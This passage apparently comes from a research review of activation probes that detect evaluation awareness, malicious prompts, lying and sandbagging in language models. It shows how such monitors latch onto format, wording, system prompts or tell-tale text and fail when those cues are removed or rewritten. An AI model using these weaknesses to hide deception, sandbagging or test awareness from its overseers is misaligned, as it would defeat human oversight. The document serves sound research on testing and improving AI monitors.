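In the first version of the experiment, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer when it converted a request, for instance in a field marked "Answer:". The probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites before Devbunova removed these leaked answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The leaked answers were an off-target change that counteracted the effect of the format, and without the audit they would have made the probe look considerably more robust than it was.

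Whether the 94.5% are errors depends on which property the detector is meant to detect. Devbunova labels prompts by their purpose, but a real request written as a four-option question looks like a test, so a detector meant to pick up that resemblance may be right to flag it. A study using this probe could then still provide some evidence about the effect of benchmark layout, but not about the effect of a model believing it is being tested.

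### What the repaired probe may have learned

The paired probe can't rely on benchmark layout, but it could use other shortcuts. All the real requests, in both layouts, came from ShareGPT, and none of the tests did. A probe that recognised the topics ShareGPT users ask about would do well in all four groups without representing anything about evaluation. The conversational tests are also a rough stand-in, as Devbunova acknowledges. The first line of a dialogue doesn't test anything without its question. It may also read unlike a message to an assistant, and a probe could use that difference alone to tell it from a ShareGPT request.

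DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the real requests that appeared in benchmark format, while the benchmark questions in that format came from their original sources. A probe could therefore tell these two groups apart by DeepSeek-V3's writing style. A fairer comparison would have the same model rewrite the prompts in all four groups, so that its style didn't distinguish them.

The paired probe's test data can't rule out any of this, because Devbunova trained the probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the rest, which came from the same datasets and rewriter. A ShareGPT request could also have been in the training data while its rewrite was in the test data, unless the split kept such pairs together.

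Another result suggests that the paired probe did not learn a general concept of a test. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing safety, and neither probe flagged any of them. These prompts exist to test models, so a probe that detected this purpose should have flagged them all. Many are short, plain requests that a malicious user might send, so a probe that detected test-like appearance could reasonably not flag them. The paired probe's near-perfect scores apply only to the kinds of test it was trained on.

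Matched pairs, like the 16 in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoid the problem of different sources. But the test version in those pairs may explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so a probe could learn to detect these mentions and miss a prompt that only resembles a test.

Devbunova studied one model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. For models under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the task's format or artificial-looking details such as invented names. At around 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and roughly 35% of the reasons were that the model remembered a benchmark or had inferred the prompt's purpose.

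The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that determined its answer, but an analysis of which words influenced the classification supports the same conclusion. The top 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in the smaller of two Phi-3 models and about 45% in the larger. A larger model may therefore give a probe more than layout to learn from, but the probe can still rely on layout alone if layout coincides with the label in the training data.

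### Harmful wording and harmful requests

Probes for malicious requests have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on mixtures of harmful requests and ordinary instructions or questions, using the activations of each prompt's last token. The probes classified over 98% of held-out prompts from the same datasets correctly, but they often did worse than chance on harmful prompts from other datasets. The accuracy of one probe in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench. The corresponding probe in the 70-billion-parameter version did even worse, falling to 16.7% and 13.0%.

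Wang and colleagues tested how much of the original accuracy required a language model by training Naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate the probability of each label from counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most combinations of datasets. Because a classifier that uses only these counts could pass the same test, passing it is poor evidence that a probe detects harm. The result does not prove that the probes were also counting words.

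To separate wording from harm, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while preserving its grammar and length. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. A detector of harm should classify these cleaned prompts as benign. Across three models, four malicious datasets and two benign ones, the probes misclassified 63% to 92% of them as malicious. Logistic regression and a small neural network made about as many errors as the original type of classifier.

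Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts to remove the phrasing typical of malicious datasets. The table shows the share of prompts classified correctly by probes trained with benign prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

| Model | Dataset | Harmful, original phrasing | Harmless, original phrasing | Harmless, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
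| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The content in the last two columns is harmless, so the difference between them must come from how GPT-4o worded the prompts. Individual words also affect the probes, which raised false alarms on 40–80% of prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

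The table lacks a fourth combination, harmful requests in paraphrased form. The probes should classify nearly all of these as benign if they respond only to phrasing, but should still catch some if they respond partly to harm. Without this group, the experiment shows that typical phrasing is often enough to trigger a flag, but not how much the harmful content adds. The cleaning may also have made off-target changes. GPT-4o was instructed to substitute harmless words that sounded like the dangerous ones, with examples such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the false alarms may be reactions to odd sentences.

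Wang and colleagues also asked the three models directly whether prompts were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly, which the researchers take as evidence that the models understand harm but the probes don't use that understanding. This may well be true, but they report these judgments only for the original datasets, where phrasing and harm coincide, and naive Bayes also did well on such data. A fair comparison with the probes would require asking the models about the cleaned prompts.

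### Lies, personas and obedience

With probes for lying, some spurious features are harder to see in the text, such as whether an answer follows instructions or how likely the model was to give it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used 8,916 responses to test eight probes from earlier work. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even when the character would believe it.

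Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every true answer followed the assistant's system prompt and every false one followed a character's, so the system prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. The researchers then put both answers after the same character's prompt, for instance pairing the flat-earther's prompt once with the flat-earther's answer and once with the assistant's. Several probes now scored below 0.5, which means they ranked false answers above true ones more often than not.

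This might have happened only because the model would never have written the assistant's answer in that setting. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant's prompt, so that the false answer was the unnatural one. Most probes did better than in the same-persona test, and one probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991. Unnatural text alone therefore can't explain the failures. The probes seem to depend on which answer fits its setting.

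Three further tests set truth against a particular alternative:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and nearly all the earlier answers in the conversation are wrong. The false answer to the next question is then far more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The false answer matches her belief.
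- **Compliance.** The system prompt demands a number in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones, for four of the earlier probes and a new one the researchers built.

| Probe and model | Own prompts | Same persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
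|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions, Llama 3.3 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies to one prompt, Llama 3.3 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in a chat, Llama 3.3 | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Did you lie?", Llama 3.3 | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Did you lie?", Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
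| New probe, Llama 3.3 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New probe, Gemma 4 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored well below 0.5 on compliance, rating false answers that followed instructions as more honest than true answers that disobeyed them. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance, but it ranked answers backwards on most of the characters' own responses and on every pair in the persona-belief test.

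#### Training on opposed data

Von Klinski and colleagues made the new probe by adding to the training data of the probe trained on simple facts in a chat. The original data consist of true and false statements about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, in both positive and negative forms. The additions are questions about chemical symbols, with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the system prompt says always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes", labelled honest, and "No", labelled a lie. The honest answer therefore disobeys the instruction. It is also very improbable, because the models assigned over 99% of the probability to the obedient answer.

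On Llama, this raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on compliance and from 0.885 to 0.976 on the same-persona test. The probe did about as well when the researchers dropped the chemical symbols and used cities and translations for the forced answers, so the improvement came from the opposed answers, not the extra topic.

The perfect compliance score is weaker evidence than the same-persona result because, as the researchers point out, they designed the training data to remove the features that the three tests target. The personas were not in the training data, and the results for them vary more. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored only 0.693 for the *Harry Potter* wizard in the same-persona test.

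#### A probe that passed three tests and failed the fourth

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three targeted tests but only 0.171 on the same-persona test. The targeted tests ruled out likelihood, persona belief and compliance one at a time, but they did not predict this failure.

According to *Did you lie?* (2026), the system prompts in the probe's training data told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The model said which country a city was in and was then asked whether it had lied. The probe read the activations at the yes-or-no reply. Honest models and those that denied lying would both say "no", so the reply alone did not determine the label. This was only a partial safeguard, because the system prompt still determined it. The same-persona test removes that cue.

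It is unclear whether this explains the 0.171, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude only that other confounding features probably remain. The targeted tests also use narrow material, mostly sums and simple facts about numbers, whereas the characters dispute facts about medicine, astronomy and history. A probe may also be robust to each spurious feature separately but not to several at once. For example, a flat-earther's false answer is simultaneously likely, obedient and consistent with the character's beliefs.

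#### When a falsehood is not a lie

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two deception probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on answers that look deceptive but that they label honest. One probe was trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play. Both wrongly flagged 87–100% of openly sarcastic answers, answers from a game of giving only wrong answers, and lines an actor recited in rehearsal. They flagged fewer than 36% of paraphrases and translations of deceptive lines, and of answers from the viewpoint of an alien. The low rate for the alien may be weak evidence about whether the probes respond to intent, since in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. The role-play probe flagged 96% of answers in the voice of a medieval peasant, while the instruction-trained probe flagged 4%.

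This last result would be scored differently under von Klinski and colleagues' definition. They label a medieval physician's sincere error as a lie because the assistant knows the claim is false, whereas Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's sincere error as honest because nobody intends to mislead. Flagging a falsehood spoken in character is therefore correct in the first study and a false alarm in the second. Researchers need to choose the definition before the test because it determines which answers count as errors.

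### Listing, crossing and reporting

The first step in testing a detector is to list the features that might correlate with the label. Gupta and colleagues suggest checking for role-play, high-stakes language, sentiment, formatting and length. The studies above add the dataset an input came from, who or what wrote it, the system prompt, typical words and phrases, the probability of the text, and whether the text follows instructions. Training a simple word-count classifier on the same data is a quick way to find more features, because its largest weights show which words separate the classes.

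The next step is to cross each candidate feature with the label, so that both the positives and the negatives include inputs with the feature and inputs without it. This takes four groups of inputs, or cells, per candidate. Crossing all the features with each other soon becomes impractical, since six two-valued features and a label make 2⁷ = 128 cells. Crossing the six with the label one at a time takes at most 24. A few extra cells should then set several features against the label at once, as the same-persona test did. If a language model writes some of the cells, it should write or rewrite all of them, and somebody should check a sample for leaked answers and other accidents.

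If the detector fails, researchers can retrain it on crossed data. The features they crossed will no longer help it fit the training data, but other features still might, so they need to test the new detector on features that its training data did not cross.

The results should include the flag rate in every cell, because an average over all inputs can hide a complete failure in one of them. Suppose 95% of the test data have the usual pairing of purpose and layout, and 5% have the opposite pairing. Devbunova's standard probe would be right about 94.6% of the time overall, despite getting nearly every prompt in the smaller group wrong. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), for example, the lie detectors had overall AUROCs of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Almost all the deceptive answers in the test data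 were produced with an added instruction meant to elicit them. On the 271 and 122 deceptive answers produced without one, AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model and the version of the detector.

Each rare cell therefore needs enough inputs. With 100 inputs in a cell and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a working detector from one that fails as badly as these did. AUROC can also be calculated between cells. The most revealing comparison is between positives without the spurious feature and negatives with it, such as conversational tests and real requests in benchmark form. A detector that responds to layout will have an AUROC close to 0 here, even if its overall AUROC is high.

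A rewriting study should include a cell of tests that its own rewriter has given a new surface form but left recognisable as tests. A detector that correctly measures how much an input resembles a test should still flag them. The standard probe flagged none of Devbunova's conversational tests, so it would probably stop flagging almost any test rewritten as a chat message, even if the model could still easily tell that it was a test.

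## Choosing held-out data for the detector

Researchers usually evaluate a detector by setting aside a random part of their labelled inputs, often a fifth, and training on the rest. Both parts then contain the same correlations, so a random split can expose a detector that has memorised individual examples, but not one that relies on a pattern found throughout the collection, such as headings that appear mainly in tests.

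Testing on entirely separate datasets may not help either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probe from 16 prompt pairs and tested it on four other datasets. One of the four, WildChat, consists of real conversations and the other three are benchmarks, so format is again correlated with purpose. A probe could therefore do well on this data by recognising the format of benchmark questions.

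### What each kind of split can reveal

*We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) compared random splits with fresh samples of similar text on seven language tasks. In one task, a classifier had to tell whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. On random splits, it made 81% fewer errors than guessing. The reduction fell to 70% when the test sentences were longer than any in training, and to 45% on sentences from a different collection of books. Even splits designed to be difficult overestimated performance on most of the tasks, so the researchers recommend using several independent test sets. Random splits could also favour the wrong system. Removing one component from a grammatical tagger made it slightly worse on random splits but slightly better on new text.

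For a detector, the main options are these:

| Split | Held out of training | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual inputs | Memorising examples | Any shortcut that holds throughout the collection |
| By source | Whole datasets | Recognising a dataset by its topic or format | Shortcuts that the datasets share |
| By style | Some ways of writing | Relying on the tone of the training examples | Relying on something that stays the same in every style |
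| By rewriter | All text from one language model | Recognising one rewriter's habits | Habits that language models have in common |
| Tell-tale text removed | Passages that state the answer | Reading the label off the text | Subtler clues in the remaining text |

#### Holding out a source

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Random splits gave an AUROC of 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B. Holding out one whole dataset at a time for testing lowered the AUROC to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some datasets' official test sets gave 0.997, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

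Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could often get the label right by recognising the dataset. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time. Accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop. Fomin also pooled scores from a different probe for each dataset, so differences in the probes' score levels may account for some of the fall in the overall AUROC.

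The results varied so much across datasets that the average is a poor guide to any of them. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none.

Held-out data from new sources should also include examples of both labels. When Wang and colleagues trained a probe in Llama-3.1-70B on a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions, it correctly classified 94.6% of harmless prompts from a new source but only 0.5% of harmful prompts from HarmBench. The probe seems to have labelled nearly every unfamiliar prompt harmless, so it would have looked reliable if tested only on new harmless prompts.

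Leaving out a source reveals little if the remaining sources have the same fault. If a researcher has a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks and leaves out one, the detector can still learn from the other eleven that multiple-choice questions are tests.

#### Holding out a rewriter

Holding out a source is no substitute for holding out a rewriter, because a model's writing habits carry over to new topics. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five models had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Classifiers still reached 91.4% after another model had paraphrased every response, and 88.9% after the researchers had shuffled the words. With four open models, a classifier trained on responses to one set of prompts was right 92.4% of the time on responses to prompts from WildChat.

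These were responses, and a model may leave fewer traces when it rewrites someone else's prompt. But rewriting can still unintentionally change a classifier's output. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers that guess facts about a text's author more often predicted an older person with stronger moral concerns after a language model had rewritten the text.

Training on one model's text can also make a detector worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on one to ten real spam emails plus imitations written by GPT-4o-mini. Adding enough imitations to double the number of positive examples improved the best probes about as much as doubling the real emails would have. Adding enough to multiply that number by ten or twenty made performance worse. The researchers suspect this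 happened because the probes began to fit GPT-4o-mini's style.

To hold out a rewriter, a researcher trains the detector on rewrites by one model and tests it on rewrites by another. All the rewrites for Devbunova's paired probe came from DeepSeek-V3, so this test would show how much of the probe's improvement depended on patterns specific to that model's rewrites.

### Thirty-six versions of one probe

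The wording of the training prompts is another thing to vary. A difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness needs prompts that identify the task as a test and prompts that suggest deployment, and studies normally use one wording for each. For *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël wrote six framings of each kind. The evaluation framings included a benchmark and a trial watched by supervisors, and the deployment framings included a private chat and an agent partway through a job. Crossing them gave 36 pairs. Noël used the same task texts with every framing, so any difference between the resulting directions had to come from the framings.

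Noël then scored all 36 directions on the same 400 prompts, a standard test set that Nguyen and colleagues had also used. The score is the absolute difference between the AUROC and 0.5, at the layer where that difference is largest. The table gives the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (B). All three rows use the same evaluation framing, the trial watched by supervisors. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

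| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an application's users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first framing would conclude that larger models represent tests more distinctly, and one who chose the last would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies disagree about the sign, and both their correlations fall within the range Noël found.

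Correlations across four models can easily arise by chance, so Noël split the 400 test prompts in half and measured each trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after the usual correction for using half the data. The trends therefore depended mainly on the framings, and much less on which prompts were in the test set.

The directions also differed between pairs of framings. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but with different task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For directions built from different pairs, it was only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A single task text was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly (0.9925), so adding more texts would not have made the directions from different pairs more similar.

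Two reasonable probes for evaluation awareness can therefore disagree about the same edit. Suppose their directions are 68° apart, and a rewrite moves the activations one unit in a direction 32° from the first and 100° from the second. The first score rises by 0.85 (cos 32°) and the second falls by 0.17 (cos 100° = −0.17), so the rewrite looks much more like a test on the first score and slightly less like one on the second. Scoring each rewrite with several probes built from different framings would expose such disagreements.

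Each of those probes should stay fixed throughout the study, because refitting can make an edit seem to change what the model represents more than it does. Jayabahu measured how well probes recovered a secret bit under 14 variants of a system prompt. A single probe, fitted once on a reference prompt, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. Fitting a new probe for each variant gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, so most of that variation came from refitting.

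### Word counts and meaningless directions

A surface-form baseline, such as the word-count classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained, shows how well a detector could perform using length or vocabulary alone. On the 400 standard prompts, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. A classifier using counts of 725 words reached 0.993 on held-out prompts. The prompts labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, distinguished by words such as "choice" and "would", while the others are real requests with words such as "write" and "message".

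The comparison shows that a probe could do well on these prompts by responding to their format or vocabulary. It does not show that counting words works better than probing, because the word-count classifier was trained on labels from this test set and the probes were built from other data.

Another kind of baseline measures how well a probe can do when there is nothing meaningful to find. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising the tag of each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy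 on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

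The control score used to measure selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe, because random tags are easier to learn from activations in which individual words are easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method partly for this reason, after a probe found to be highly selective in other tests still scored 74.48% on random tags.

The control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes were only recognising an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. It gave all activations at the same position one random label, and compared probes trained on these labels with probes trained on the real ones. Researchers could similarly give each prompt dataset one random label. If a probe learns those labels as easily as the real ones, it may only be recognising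 the dataset.

#### Directions without a meaning

A difference-of-means probe built from separate data can't memorise the labels of its test set, so Noël adapted the control. One of the two published studies had released 204 pairs of prompts for building its direction. The real direction averages the differences within the pairs. The control reverses a random selection of those differences first:

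d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two prompts in pair i, and each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. The calculation uses the same prompts and layers as before, but the direction no longer points from one label to the other.

Such a direction can still score well by chance, because the measure counts distance from 0.5 on either side and takes the best layer. If a meaningless direction had a 10% chance of reaching some score at each layer, it would have a 65% chance of reaching it in at least one of ten independent layers (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Tests and real requests also differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction will often separate them a little.

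The published score for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.211. Meaningless directions averaged 0.148 (70% of the published score) with one prompt format and 0.206 (98%) with another. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and meaningless directions averaged 0.220 (116%) and 0.203 (107%) with the same two formats. None of the four models had a score at least two standard deviations above the average for its meaningless directions in both formats, and the released code does not record which format the study used.

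Scores of this size, on this test set, can't distinguish a direction that carries information about evaluation from one that doesn't. These results therefore do not prove that the published directions carry no such information. Probes for refusal had the same problem. Of 11 combinations of model and concept, including refusal and evaluation awareness, only three clearly beat their controls.

### Why more framings help and more test items do not

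In the table of Qwen2.5 scores, the smallest model scores higher than the largest with the private-chat framing (0.242 vs. 0.188) but lower with the agent framing (0.170 vs. 0.217). A larger test set would make all four scores more precise, but the order would still depend on the framing. Finding out which model scores higher in general requires testing more framings.

Noël quantified this with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on choices such as who marks an exam. It splits the variance of the scores into parts. Let σ²ₘ be the variance between models, σ²ₘf the variance from models responding differently to different framings, σ²ₘᵢ the variance from models responding differently to different test items, and σ²ᵣ the remainder. With k framings and n blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

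Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn)

This is the share of the variance that reflects lasting differences between the models. A framing that raised every model's score equally would not change the comparison between them.

If σ²ₘ is set to 1, the ratios and coefficients Noël reports imply values of roughly 47 for σ²ₘf, 3.5 for σ²ₘᵢ and 4 for σ²ᵣ, with 100 items in a block.

| Framings | Test items | Calculation | Reliability |
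|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 47 + 3.5 + 4) | 0.018 |
| 1 | 400 | 1 / (1 + 47 + 0.875 + 1) | 0.020 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 / (1 + 47 + 0.035 + 0.04) | 0.021 |
| 10 | 400 | 1 / (1 + 4.7 + 0.875 + 0.1) | 0.15 |
| 50 | 400 | 1 / (1 + 0.94 + 0.875 + 0.02) | 0.35 |

Using a hundred times as many items barely changes the result, because the 47 is not divided by n, the number of items. Using ten framings makes the comparison about seven times as reliable. With enough framings, the items become the main source of error, so at 400 items no number of framings can raise the reliability much above 0.5. Researchers conventionally want 0.8.

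Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.8 requires about nine framings, assuming that the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. This assumption is generous, because the published scores span 0.102 but the averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. For OLMo-2, a model family from another developer, the measured variances gave an estimate of ten framings without that assumption.

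Averaging also assumes that all the framings measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this a formal condition for averaging over versions of a prompt. The assumption is doubtful here, because a model might reasonably treat a leaderboard benchmark differently from a trial watched by supervisors, and directions with a cosine of 0.37 may partly represent different properties. Noël recommends reporting the score for every framing, which lets readers see such differences.

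#### The same problem with judges

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to judges that grade language models' responses. With a single judge, adding test items could not raise reliability above a ceiling set by how differently the judges rank the models. For MT-Bench, a popular set of test questions, the ceiling was 0.600 for a pool of nine judges and 0.798 for the six current judges.

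Asking judges which of two responses was better, instead of asking for a grade, raised the ceiling to 0.986. It also introduced an order bias, with a response winning 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. Having a judge compare an original prompt with its rewrite, in both orders, may therefore be more reliable than having it rate each separately, though Anand's judges assessed quality, not resemblance to a test.

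The wording of a judge's prompt also affects its results. Fomin tried four wordings on attacks hidden in documents. The share of attacks caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the share of harmless prompts flagged ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%.

### What survived the reanalysis

One of the two published findings held up under Noël's criticism. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported a correlation of +0.600 between score and model size across 15 models. Larger models tend to have more layers to choose from, so picking the best layer could have produced the trend. Subtracting the contribution of that choice lowered the correlation only to +0.561. Noël could not run the control with meaningless directions on these models, some of which have 70 billion parameters, so the finding has passed only the weaker check.

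The other study, by Archit Manek, had reported that the best layer's depth changes with model size. The scores at neighbouring layers were so similar that a new random sample of test items typically moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. The depth may well change with size, but this method can't measure it precisely enough to tell.

Noël's main results come from four Qwen2.5 models, which is very few for estimating variance between models. Repeating the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2 gave the same pattern, though the numbers differed. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance for Qwen2.5, 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. The variance from framings was 13.4 times that from items for Qwen2.5 but only 2.1 times for OLMo-2, so the calculation above would give a much less extreme result for OLMo-2. In all three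 families, the correlation with model size could be positive or negative depending on the framing.

The software implementation also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which tokens they averaged over. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single factor. At one stage, changing how line breaks were encoded reversed the sign of a main result.

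### Styles left out of training

Rewriting often changes a text's tone, so a detector for rewritten inputs has to work on tones absent from its training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how well deception probes handle new styles in Gemma 3 models of four sizes. Kumar told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. On answers in the models' normal style, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight other styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter one.

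Next, Kumar trained probes on normal answers plus four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) and tested them on the other four.

| Unseen style | 27B, normal training | 27B, with four styles |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The smaller model improved by a similar amount, from 0.916 to 0.979. Training on a few styles therefore carried over to others, which is encouraging if a rewriter is likely to produce unanticipated styles.

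The extra styles account for only about 0.06 of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983. Kumar also chose a different layer of the 27-billion-parameter model for the second experiment, and at that layer the probe with normal training already scored 0.921 on the unseen styles. Kumar attributes the original collapse entirely to narrow training data, but the choice of layer seems to have mattered more.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect deception or the instruction to lie. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite its instructions, and the probes scored these as deceptive just as reliably as the actual lies. Testing on held-out styles can't reveal which one the probes detect because every style used the same instructions. Testing on data from other sources can reveal more. The probe for the largest model, trained on the factual questions in their normal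 style, had an AUROC of 0.460 on lies told in role-play and 0.147 on a benchmark where models contradict their own beliefs.

### Removing the text that gives the answer away

A model instructed to underperform may mention those instructions in its reasoning, and a probe can then succeed by detecting the mention. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested probes for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. When it filtered out the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as those in system prompts and written reasoning, the probes' AUROCs fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

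The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. For sandbagging, the probes had an AUROC of 0.89 on the unfiltered data and 0.51 on these models. For bias, the figures were 0.74 and 0.58. The comparison changes the model as well as the text, so some of the decline may come from the extra training. But 0.51 is close to guessing, and a probe with that score would be useless for detecting sandbagging in a model that didn't mention it.

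Researchers can also remove such evidence when they train a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a deception probe trained on identical statements under honest and dishonest instructions. The training leaves out the last five tokens of each response, so it includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. This prevents the probe from learning to recognise false statements. It could still learn to recognise the dishonest instructions, because the model's activations during the response may reflect them. Leaving words out of a probe's data is therefore a weaker test than removing them from the prompt.

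For evaluation awareness, the text that gives a test away includes words such as "benchmark" and "test", and sentences about grading or supervision. A rewriter used to make a prompt look real will delete these first. If a probe depends on them, its score will then suggest that the rewrite worked, even if the model can still recognise the test from its contrived scenario.

### A minimum test set

A detector for rewritten inputs needs a held-out set that includes rewrites with known labels. For a detector that measures how much an input resembles a test, one workable design starts with 100 tests and 100 real requests from datasets not used in training. Two language models that wrote none of the training data each rewrite half of these prompts, producing two rewrites per prompt. Together with the originals, this gives 600 inputs in six groups.

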